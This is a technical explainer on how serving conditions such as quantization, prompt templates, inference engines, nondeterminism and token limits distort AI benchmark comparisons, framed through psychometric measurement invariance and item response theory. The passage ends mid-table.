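# Comparing AI models fairly when they are evaluated under different serving conditions

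## What happens between a model's weights and its benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually its average mark. Companies use these scores to advertise new models, researchers use them to track progress, and safety teams rely on them when deciding whether a model is fit for release. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy or sell access to one. Two evaluators can therefore test the same model under different conditions. One might run it on its own machines with each weight stored in 16 bits, while the other uses an outside provider that has compressed the weights to 4 bits. They might also put different instructions before the questions.

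The serving condition of a test is everything other than the released weights and the test questions that can affect the score, including the numerical precision, the software, the provider, the prompt, the program that runs the model through a task, and the limits on its output. When two models earn different scores under different serving conditions, the gap may come from the models or from the conditions, and telling which requires knowing how the conditions affect the score. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, is a useful example because the developer, the provider and the evaluator all affect the result even though it is about as simple as a benchmark gets.

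### From question to tokens

The evaluator first puts the question and its options into a template. The research group Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA Diamond and found that each worded the prompt differently. The prompt in EleutherAI's version ends with an instruction to think step by step. The one in OpenAI's simple-evals also includes that instruction, and requires the last line to give the letter in a set format. Groq's openbench keeps the set format but omits the step-by-step instruction, while the script OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models only asks for the final answer as a letter. Two of the four programs also add a system message (a standing instruction that precedes the user's text) for some or all models.

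A second template, set by the model's developer, goes around this. Developers train chat models on conversations in a particular layout, with special markers at the start and end of each message and a label for its author. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes correct use of the company's layout as critical to getting the models' best capabilities, and asks users to remove the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. Whoever runs the model has to apply the layout, and may apply an outdated one. The developer's tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and the special markers. The gpt-oss tokenizer has 201,088 tokens.

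The tokens then go to an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates text. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Each engine has its own defaults. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) traced one such default in the engine Ollama, which adds a start-of-text marker to the prompt even when the evaluator has already applied the model's template by hand. Someone who runs the engine can find and remove the extra marker. On a managed platform, where a company hosts the model and sells access through an endpoint, the evaluator cannot see the engine. A router, which forwards each request to one of several providers, adds another layer between the evaluator and the engine.

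### Rounding the weights

Nearly all of the engine's work is multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the products. Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and money. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, at 14.96 GiB in 16-bit form and 4.58 GiB at a common 4-bit level. Each copy made with a particular method and format is called a build.

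The rounding is simple enough to do by hand. Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, give the general rule. Divide each weight x by a scale Δ, round to the nearest value the format contains, and store that; to use the weight, multiply by Δ again:

x_q = round(x / Δ),  x̂ = Δ · x_q

The 4-bit format FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. In MXFP4, an industry standard built on it, every block of 32 weights shares one scale, which must be a power of two. The standard recipe picks the scale so that the largest weight in the block, divided by the scale, falls between 4 and 8. If the largest weight is 0.70, the scale is 0.125, and four weights from that block are rounded as follows.

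| Original weight | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest FP4 value | Multiplied back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.60 | 6 | 0.7500 | +0.0500 |
| −0.33 | −2.64 | −3 | −0.3750 | −0.0450 |
| 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | −0.0275 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | −0.0200 |

If the four inputs multiplied by these weights all equal 1, the weighted sum is 0.48 with the original weights and 0.4375 with the rounded ones. Rounding a whole model makes billions of such small substitutions, and the resulting errors only partly cancel.

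Two builds labeled MXFP4 can turn the same weight into different values. If the largest weight in the block had been 0.95, dividing it by the scale would have given 7.6. That is above the format's top value of 6, so the weight would have come back as 0.75. Frumkin and colleagues propose a different rule, Midmax, which moves to the next larger scale once the result reaches 7. The weight then becomes 3.8, rounds to 4 and comes back as 1.00, but the smaller weights in the block are rounded more coarsely.

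Integer formats space their levels evenly instead. An INT4 scheme that stretches sixteen levels from −0.33 to 0.70 would return the four weights in the table as 0.70, −0.33, 0.08 and 0.01. This looks much better, but the example overstates the scheme's accuracy because real blocks have more than four weights, and the scale and offset also lose some precision.

Some of the names that evaluators meet on a build refer to number formats and others to methods for choosing the rounded values.

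| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 32-bit floating point, the usual high-precision yardstick |
| FP16 | 16-bit floating point, with 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the digits |
| BF16 | 16-bit floating point, with 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits: a wider range than FP16 and coarser steps |
| FP8 | 8-bit floating point, commonly with 4 exponent bits and 3 digit bits |
| INT4 | 4-bit whole numbers, with a scale and sometimes an offset for each block |
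| MXFP4 | FP4 values with one power-of-two scale per 32 weights; 4.25 bits per weight |
| NVFP4 | Nvidia's variant, with a finer scale per 16 weights; 4.5 bits per weight |
| GGUF | The file format of llama.cpp, with levels such as Q8_0 (8.5 bits per weight on Llama-3.1-8B) and Q4_K_M (4.89) |
| GPTQ | A method that rounds weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the error so far |
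| AWQ | A method that uses typical activations to find the weights that matter most and protect them |

Quantized formats can average a fractional number of bits per weight because they store scales along with the weights. In MXFP4, 32 weights of 4 bits each share one 8-bit scale, for a total of 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight. Q4_K_M averages more because llama.cpp mixes quantization levels within one file.

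The engine can also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that the weights multiply, to 4 bits along with the weights, or it can keep them at 16 bits. *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes llama.cpp's Q4_K format as weight-only, and both MXFP4 and NVFP4 as formats that round weights and activations alike, so that error enters both sides of every multiplication. This distinction can blur on chips without INT4 circuits, where the software silently converts the numbers back to FP16 before computing, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026).

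Usually the provider, or a volunteer who uploads a compressed build, decides to quantize a model. But OpenAI carried out the later stages of gpt-oss training with most of the weights already in MXFP4 and released them that way, so the developer's own version of those models is the 4-bit build, and a 16-bit build would depart from it.

Providers choose the precision of the key-value cache separately from that of the weights. As a model reads each token, it computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, that it uses again when processing later tokens. The engine keeps them in memory to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with every token. A provider short of memory can compress the cache without compressing the weights, or the reverse, so an endpoint advertised as having BF16 weights may still use a compressed cache. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), an experiment on caching,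 kept the cache at 16 bits while reducing the weights to as few as 3 bits, so that the two would not vary together.

### Choosing the next token

At the end of each pass the engine has a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It turns these into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which z is a token's logit and T a setting called temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

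If one token's score is one point higher than another's, it is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding, which engineers write as temperature zero, always picks the token with the highest score. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

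The evaluator normally sets the temperature, as far as the provider allows, and Epoch AI's four programs start from defaults of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The engine may also apply its own sampling defaults. Pape and colleagues report that Ollama by default applies a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. This can hinder calculations that have to repeat the same figures.

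Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the same question should produce the same answer every time. Often it does not, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16 that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so adding less than half that amount to 1.0 leaves it unchanged. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 therefore gives 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to raise the total to the next value, 1.0078. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

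The order of additions varies mainly because of how servers save time. One technique is batching, in which the engine processes several users' requests together. It splits up the additions differently depending on the number of requests, so a prompt can produce different tokens when it runs alone than when it runs in a batch, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes. Another technique is prefix caching. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as a long shared instruction or the history an agent resends at every step, the engine reuses the stored keys and values for that text. It then computes fewer tokens at once, which also changes how the additions are grouped.

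Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads on the graphics chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. It reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip a thousand times gave identical bits, and it attributes the variation users see to server load, which changes the batch. This account fits better with how engines generate text, though some operations do depend on thread timing. When two tokens have exactly equal scores, the choice in the engine LMDeploy depends on which thread finishes first, whereas the standard library PyTorch takes the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. An evaluator can usually make a test repeat exactly by running one request at a time on a private machine, but not as a customer of a busy endpoint.

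Differences this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show an example in which a model's likeliest next words were "know" and "have". In one run, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first gap corresponds to about 0.125 in the raw scores, which is exactly one BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32, so a single rounding could account for the whole change. Greedy decoding picks the likeliest token, so the two runs continued with different words. Every later token depends on all the earlier ones, and a reasoning model may write thousands more before it commits to an answer letter.

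Some differences between runs are harmless. Thinking Machines asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman many times at temperature zero, and the answers matched for 102 tokens before some said he was born in "Queens, New York" and others said "New York City", both true. In a long derivation, a similar difference may lead to another method and another result. Quantization also changes the token scores and can flip the same near-ties, but the rounded weights stay the same from run to run, so repeating the test on one build will not average out their effect.

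### Running out of room

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and a setting controls its length. With gpt-oss, the evaluator adds a line such as "Reasoning: low" to the system prompt, and the developer has trained the model to reason briefly, moderately or at length accordingly. When a request goes through a router, the setting takes effect only if the router passes it on. Epoch AI found one route that did not, so three nominally different reasoning levels all ran at the same level.

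The output limit can also distort a score. It caps the number of tokens in an answer, and the evaluator can't set it above the provider's maximum. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to attempt GPQA Diamond properly, and that some providers allow fewer. An answer cut off mid-argument doesn't give the letter of an option, so the marking program will most likely count it as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point.

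In agent benchmarks, such as those that involve fixing a bug in a software project, the model goes from prompt to answer dozens of times in one task. A scaffold, the program around the model, supplies the prompts, gives the model tools such as a terminal, and feeds the results back in a loop. The scaffold's author decides how much of the history to keep and when to give up. The evaluator picks the scaffold, and on these benchmarks that choice deserves at least as much attention as the number format.

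### From answer to score

To mark a GPQA answer, a program has to find the letter the model chose. Most programs search the text for a pattern, so they can miss an answer in an unexpected form. For a test in fourteen languages, OpenAI had to strip out formatting marks and look for translations of the word "Answer". Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second language model as judge, which adds another serving condition because the judge has its own prompt, precision and provider. Evaluators also need a rule for requests that return an error instead of an answer. In an experiment comparing providers, Epoch AI retried these requests up to three times and then marked them as failures, but for its public results it normally repeats them until no errors remain. Both rules are defensible, but the first measures the service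 and the second measures the model.

Finally the evaluator averages the marks. On 198 questions, one question is worth about half a percentage point.

Capability benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Code benchmarks often report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, or pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 83%. SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, uses an F1 score, which combines accuracy over all the questions with accuracy over those the model attempted.

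Safety benchmarks measure a model's refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests it declines, and its attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that extract harmful material. These attacks are often jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The two rates need not add up to 100%. For example, a badly damaged build may answer a harmful request with gibberish. A search for phrases like "I can't help" will count that as a failure to refuse, while a judge looking for usable instructions will count it as a failed attack. Evaluators also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

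Tests of dangerous abilities fall between the two families. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, for instance, covers biological and hacking tasks, which are scored like any other capability. A low score on these tests is reassuring, so a poor serving condition makes the model look safer than it is.

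## What does it mean for two scores to be comparable?

Schools faced a similar problem when they moved exams from paper to computers. In 2015, some Massachusetts students took the state exams online while others took the same exams on paper. The online group scored significantly lower, with a gap in English of nearly a full year of learning, according to Herold's *Scores Were Lower When Mass. Students Took PARCC Exams on Computers* (2019). The English gap was largest for low-performing students, special education students and English learners. By the following year, the online group's disadvantage had shrunk considerably.

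The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares 15-year-olds across countries, provides cleaner evidence. Before its 2015 round, the organisers ran a trial that randomly assigned pupils to paper or computer. *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison?* (FFT Education Datalab, 2018) reports that pupils on computers did worse in Germany, Sweden and Ireland, by as much as 20 PISA points, or about six months of schooling. In science the loss was about 0.25 standard deviations in Germany and 0.07 in Sweden, so moving both countries to computers would have lowered Germany's science score relative to Sweden's. The organisers adjusted the final results for this, but published little about how well the adjustment worked.

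Examiners call these differences mode effects. In *Making sense of mode effects*, a review for England's exams regulator, Sweiry (2025) warns that most studies compare only whole-test averages, which can hide strong effects on single questions. Sweiry traces the causes to four stages of answering: taking in the information, thinking, recording a response and revising it. Someone evaluating AI models could use almost the same list, because the prompt template changes how a question appears, a token limit restricts how much working-out fits, and the marking program changes what counts as a response.

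### Equal ability, equal chances

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other traits with tests, has a precise term for what the paper and computer exams lacked. A test has measurement invariance when equally able test-takers have the same chance of each result whatever group or condition they are in. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, credits the definition to an earlier paper by G. J. Mellenbergh and writes it as

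F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the test result, w is the ability or other trait the test should measure, v is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of results. The vertical bar means "given". If you already know someone's ability, learning their group should not help you predict their result.

Groups can have different averages under this definition. If one country's pupils know more science, they should score higher on a science test. Invariance fails only when two pupils who know the same amount of science have different chances of doing well because one of them is using a computer.

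This applies to AI if we treat models as the test-takers and serving conditions as the groups. Meredith had sex, ethnicity and age in mind but left the nature of the groups open, and researchers already treat test formats as groups. For instance, *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* examines the invariance of a tobacco dependence questionnaire across web and paper versions.

Meredith also points out that a test can be invariant for one grouping and fail for another. A benchmark might work identically on two inference engines and still behave differently for 16-bit and 4-bit weights, so an evaluator has to consider each kind of condition separately. Meredith calls invariance an idealization that no one can conclusively establish in practice. An evaluator can usefully ask how far a comparison departs from it and whether the departure is large enough to change the conclusion.

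### Four levels of invariance

The full definition covers the whole distribution of results, which is hard to check. Researchers therefore split it into levels, each adding a requirement to the one before, and usually state them with the linear factor model:

x = τ + λw + δ

The intercept τ is the expected score of a test-taker whose ability is zero, which by convention is the average ability of some reference group. The loading λ is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. The residual δ is everything else that affects the score, including luck.

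Suppose a science benchmark reports a separate percentage for chemistry, with an intercept of 50 and a loading of 10. A model with ability 1 should then score about 60, and one with ability 2 about 70. The table shows how each level could fail when the evaluator switches serving conditions.

| Level | What must match across conditions | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which abilities each part of the test reflects | A tight token limit makes the chemistry score depend mainly on how briefly a model writes |
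| Metric | Loadings | The loading falls from 10 to 8, so the two models score 58 and 66 |
| Scalar | Loadings and intercepts | The intercept falls from 50 to 47, so the two models score 57 and 67 |
| Strict | Loadings, intercepts and the variance of the residual | The expected scores stay at 60 and 70, but the typical scatter around them doubles |

A configural failure is the most serious kind. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* (2022), a study of a depression questionnaire, explains that total scores then cannot be compared at all, because the groups are in effect taking different tests.

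In the table's scalar failure, the intercept drops by 3, so every model loses 3 points. Testing both models in the new condition still gives the correct gap of 10 points, but testing the stronger model in the new condition and the weaker one in the old condition gives a gap of 7. In the metric failure, the loading drops, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 even when both models are tested in the new condition.

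Psychometricians disagree about whether strict invariance is needed. Wu, Li and Zumbo call it necessary for comparing groups, and Meredith considers it essential for anyone who uses tests to make practical decisions. According to Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (2026), the more common view is that scalar invariance is enough in practice, because it already gives equally able people the same expected score.

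Meredith's reason is that extra scatter changes who gets selected. Suppose a company uses only models that score at least 74, and a model has an expected score of 70. If its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, it has about a 2% chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the chance is about 16%. Weak models would therefore pass more often with a provider whose results vary more from run to run.

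### Differential item functioning

A straight line suits percentages but not single questions, which a model usually gets either right or wrong. For these, psychometricians use item response theory, which gives each question its own curve. The two-parameter logistic model is a common version:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The test-taker's ability is θ, and the question's difficulty is b. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability.

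Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance on a single question. Two test-takers with equal ability have unequal chances of success because the question's discrimination (a) or difficulty (b) differs between their groups. If only the difficulty differs, one group is at a disadvantage at every level of ability, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. If the discrimination differs, the disadvantage depends on ability and can even reverse, which they call non-uniform DIF. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* connects these to the levels above by matching unequal intercepts with uniform DIF and unequal loadings with non-uniform DIF.

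Serving conditions can plausibly cause both. Ollama's default repetition penalty, for example, would make a long calculation harder but barely affect a question that asks for a date.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted these curves to AI models, using the language of the test as the group. They ran 102 models on 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages and ranked the problems by difficulty in each language. Some problems kept almost the same rank in every language, but the rank of the least stable one had a standard deviation of 92 places. On a scale where 1 means that the problems rank identically in all the languages, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Translation is a bigger change than most changes of engine or precision, so these figures illustrate DIF among models but do not estimate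 its size between serving conditions.

DIF analysis also cannot detect a change that affects every question equally. If a condition raises the difficulty of every question by 0.5, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities as it would if the questions had stayed the same and the model's ability had dropped by 0.5, because θ − (b + 0.5) equals (θ − 0.5) − b. We therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether the test got harder or the model got weaker. Dhar and colleagues treat the quarter of questions with the steadiest difficulty ranks as fixed and judge the rest against them, but this finds only the questions whose difficulty changed more than the others', so it still misses a change shared by all of them.

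### Did the test change, or the test-taker?

AI evaluators can often tell whether two scores are comparable by checking the model's answers and how they were marked. If an answer stops in the middle of a derivation because it reached the token limit, or the marking program misses a correct letter because the model put it in bold, the test has changed and the score understates the model's ability, which is the same as before.

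Rounded weights are different, because they change the calculation that produces the answer. If a compressed build solves fewer problems, the build itself is weaker, and a fair test should give it a lower score. Psychometricians make the same distinction. According to Sočan, they treat a difference between groups in the trait itself as a finding about the groups, not a flaw in the measurement.

Some conditions are harder to classify. A scaffold can be part of the test, like the desk and calculator in an exam, or part of the test-taker. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, leaves the choice to the evaluator. On agent benchmarks, it treats each combination of model and scaffold as one subject, and notes that an estimate of the model's ability will then partly reflect the scaffold.

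The right comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A researcher who says that one developer's model is better than another's is making a claim about the released weights, and should therefore remove any damage a provider does by compressing them. A company choosing between two endpoints needs to know how well the service it will get performs, including the effects of any compression, so testing an uncompressed copy would not tell it what it needs to know.

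| What happened | Claim about the released weights | Claim about the service |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's marking program missed correct answers | Fix it and mark again | Fix it and mark again |
| The evaluator set too low a token limit | Raise the limit | Raise it to what users can have |
| The provider's maximum cut answers off | Test the model elsewhere | Keep the result |
| The provider compressed the weights | Test a copy at the released precision | Keep the result |
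| A router dropped the reasoning setting | Test the model elsewhere | Keep the result and report the setting that users actually get |

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, take the service view when they compare five pieces of inference software. One of them, Ollama, needs the weights in its own file format, and the conversion may alter them slightly. They count any resulting difference as an effect of choosing Ollama, since a user could not avoid it. Someone interested only in the weights would treat the same difference as an error.

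A claim about the weights of gpt-oss should be tested at 4-bit precision, because OpenAI released them mostly at that precision. Tests of dangerous abilities may need a different reference condition, because the concern is often what a capable attacker could do with the weights. In that case, the model should be tested under the most favorable conditions the attacker could arrange, even if no provider offers them.

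### The gap between two models

Once the evaluator has chosen a reference condition to suit the claim, the effect of serving conditions on a comparison comes down to subtraction. Call the score a model would earn in the reference condition, averaged over random variation, its true score. The shift is the change in that score when only the serving condition changes. Then:

observed score of A = true score of A + shift of A

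observed score of B = true score of B + shift of B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

observed gap = true gap + (shift of A − shift of B)

Scores also vary randomly between runs. Suppose model A has a true score of 70 and model B a true score of 72.

| | A | B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference condition | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| Shifts of −3 and −3 | 67 | 69 | −2 |
| Shifts of −1 and −4 | 69 | 68 | +1 |

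In the second row, both scores are wrong by 3 points, but the gap between them is exactly right. In the third row, A's score is nearly correct, but the wrong model is ahead because the two scores shifted unequally. An unequal shift reverses the order whenever it favors the weaker model by more than the true gap. A very small one can therefore reverse a lead of half a point, while almost none would reverse a lead of 15 points.

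The formula also applies when both models run under the same condition. Matching conditions removes one source of unequal shifts, but the models may still respond differently to the condition they share. Masoudian and colleagues found such differences among three small models run at 16 bits without random sampling. They switched from Hugging Face's standard software to vLLM and measured the average size of the change over 14 metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.025 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.001 for Llama-3.2-1B, and zero to three decimal places for Gemma-3-1B. Moving the same models to LangChain, a toolkit that adds its own layer of prompt formatting, affected Llama most, with an average change of 0.049, compared with 0.009 for Qwen and 0.002 for Gemma.

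These averages ignore direction, so they do not show which model gained or lost on a particular benchmark. But they do show that how much a score changes with the software depends on the model. An evaluator who moved all three models to vLLM would have treated them identically and still changed the gaps between their scores.

### Why one model's penalty does not fit another

The logistic formula shows why correcting every model by the shift measured on one model fails, even when the condition affects every model in the same way. For example, if compression lowers one model's score by 3 points, adding 3 points to every compressed score won't correct them all.

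Suppose a question has a discrimination of 1, and a new serving condition raises its difficulty from 0 to 0.5.

| Ability | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 10.9 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 2.8 |

The stronger model loses about a quarter as much because it was so likely to succeed that a slightly harder question barely affects it. The weaker model is on the steep part of the curve, where a small change in difficulty has the most effect. An evaluator who measured only the weaker model's loss and added it back to the stronger model's score would get an impossible 103.3%.

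The gap between the two models also grows, from 22 points to 30, although both faced the same harder question. In the gap formula, the true gap is 22.2 points and the unequal shift adds 8. The order of the models does not change in this example, but the 30-point gap overstates the stronger model's lead.

A partial remedy is to compare scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale both models lose exactly 0.5, and adding it back recovers both original scores. But a benchmark average mixes questions of many difficulties, so the correction is only approximate for a whole test. It also assumes that the condition changes the questions' difficulty by the same amount for every model. The vLLM results do not fit that assumption, because the switch caused statistically significant changes for Qwen on 10 of the 11 metrics that Masoudian and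 colleagues tested, and for Llama and Gemma on none.

### Comparing individuals on a leaderboard

Most research on invariance concerns group averages, such as whether one country's pupils outperform another's, but a leaderboard compares individual models. It often ranks one model above another when the two ran under different conditions, and readers infer that the higher one is more able.

Scalar invariance guarantees that two equally able test-takers have the same expected score. Someone reading a leaderboard has the reverse problem of inferring abilities from scores, and Sočan shows that scalar invariance does not justify this inference. Even when the loadings and intercepts match perfectly, two test-takers from different groups with the same total score can have different expected abilities.

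This happens because every score contains some luck. The best estimate of a test-taker's ability therefore lies somewhere between what the score alone suggests and the average of their group, and the less reliable the test, the closer it lies to the group average. Sočan measures reliability with a coefficient called omega, the share of the variation in total scores that comes from the trait. The difference in expected ability between two test-takers with the same score, one from group F and one from group R, is

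κ(1 − ω_F) + (ω_F − ω_R)C

where κ is the amount by which F's average ability exceeds R's, and C is the score they share, expressed as a distance from R's average on the ability scale. The difference disappears at every score only if the groups have equal average ability and the test is equally reliable in both.

Suppose a leaderboard tests some models through their developers' own services and the rest through other providers. Suppose also that the first group is on average half a standard deviation more able, and that omega is 0.8 in both groups. Two models with the same score, one from each group, would then differ in expected ability by 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.1 standard deviations. Sočan provisionally treats such a bias as negligible if it is under 0.2. In a reanalysis of a ten-question survey of psychological resilience that compared people with more and less education, the bias exceeded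 0.2 only for people who scored 12 or less out of 40.

So the problem is often small, but omega depends on who takes the test as well as on the questions. If a test has an omega of 0.90 for a broad set of models, the formula for omega gives 0.69 for a set whose abilities are only half as spread out, because the differences in ability shrink while the luck stays the same. The models at the top of a leaderboard, where readers look most closely at the order, are such a set.

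Adjusting each model's score toward its group's average would be statistically sensible but hard to defend to a developer, whose model would lose points because of how other models tested the same way had scored. A better response is to make the scores more reliable by adding questions, or by repeating runs where run-to-run variation is the problem. The bias vanishes as reliability (omega) approaches 1.

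### Do models have a trait to measure?

Apart from the gap formula, everything above assumes that there is some ability for the test to measure. Psychometricians have decades of evidence for particular traits in people but much less for traits in AI models, and the evidence on personality suggests that models don't have such traits.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a standard 50-item questionnaire and compared their answers with those of about a million people. The questionnaire includes opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. The models often agreed with both. On a measure of this tendency, people average about 0 and a program that always agreed would score 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the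 other two models scored 1.5. The researchers then asked the models to play a range of characters and answer another questionnaire. When people take it, its questions fall into five clusters, one for each supposed dimension of personality. None of the models reproduced the five clusters in any of the prompt settings, which is a configural failure, the most basic kind.

Those models are now old, but the prompt still has a large influence on newer ones. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters on two personality inventories. They varied the character each model was to play, and separately reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. In most models, rewording the task instruction or changing the symbols for the answer options affected the answers more than paraphrasing the character or the question did.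 For a substantial share of the questions, these superficial changes accounted for more of the explained variation than the choice of character. If two models were given different prompts, a difference in their personality scores could in many cases come from the prompts.

The same doubt applies to ability. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers cannot assume invariance even between two language models. Their example is MMLU, a broad knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model further on legal texts will raise its average, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence has risen. If two models can reach the same total through different mixtures of specialized knowledge, there may be no single quantity w for the score to reflect. The paper accepts that benchmarks are still useful for ranking models.

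This is a good objection to calling a benchmark score a measurement of intelligence. It matters much less for whether serving conditions distort a comparison, because the gap formula contains only scores. The shift is the difference between the scores the same model earns on the same questions under two conditions. An evaluator can measure it by running the test twice, whether or not the model has any underlying trait.

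A pupil who has answered a question on paper cannot answer it afresh on a computer, so the PISA trial had to assign different pupils to each version and compare averages. An AI model can take the same test under both conditions, because it keeps no memory between separate runs unless someone supplies it. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this with language as the condition. It pairs each model's answers to the same question in Chinese and English and studies the differences, but explicitly does not interpret them as DIF adjusted for an underlying trait. Paired comparisons, including those of serving conditions, also need a baseline for how much scores vary when the condition stays the same. *Lost in Translation* (2026), on comparing bias scores across languages, finds no earlier study that reports this baseline.

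Paired scores also have limits, because they give the shift only for the models, questions and conditions that the evaluator ran. An evaluator who has run both A and B under both conditions can calculate the difference between their shifts without any theory of ability. If B is available only through an endpoint, the evaluator has to estimate its shift another way, and estimating it from A's shift assumes that the two models respond to the change alike.

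## How much does quantization change capability scores?

Storing a model's weights in 8 bits barely affects its average score. At 4 bits, models usually lose a point or two, but some combinations of model and rounding method lose ten points or more. At 3 bits, scores on hard reasoning tasks clearly drop, especially for small models.

### Eight bits, four bits, three bits

*On the Quantization Robustness of Diffusion Language Models in Coding Benchmarks* (2026) reports that two methods from 2022, LLM.int8() and ZeroQuant, preserved the performance of GPT-style models at 8 bits, and that a third from that year, GPTQ, nearly did so at 4 bits.

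The 8-bit result has held up. *Chinese Decision* (2026) tested three small models on 307,900 decisions at 16 bits and again at 8 bits, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.018 points.

The 4-bit result has held up less well. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers five models on four benchmarks. The largest drop at any precision was 3.1 points, and each model's confidence intervals on a given benchmark overlapped across precisions, so a standard check for overlap would not flag any of the models. But overlap is weak evidence that nothing changed. Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored lower at 4-bit on all four benchmarks, by 1.5 points on average. If rounding had no effect, drops in all twelve comparisons would be as unlikely as twelve heads in a row.

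Quantizing below 4 bits lowers scores enough to see without a statistical test. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on mathematics, science and coding. Builds with 4-bit weights stayed close to the 16-bit scores. The table gives average accuracy for the more heavily quantized builds. Those in the last column also round the activations and the key-value cache to 4 bits.

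| Model | BF16 | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | 4-bit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 48.5 | 37.8 | 29.0 | 38.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 63.5 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 51.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 61.3 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 54.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 70.7 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0 | 72.6 | 72.9 | – |

In practice, quantization shifts different models' scores by different amounts. The 7B Qwen model leads the 8B Llama model by 2.2 points at 16 bits and by 10.5 with 3-bit AWQ, but trails it by 3.0 with 4-bit rounding throughout. The smaller gaps could be noise, since some of the benchmarks are short, but noise is a poor explanation for an 8-point increase in Qwen's lead.

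### Same number of bits, different method

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compared several ways of choosing the rounded values. The simplest rounds each weight to the nearest level and makes no other adjustment. The scores are averages over six reasoning benchmarks.

| Build | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
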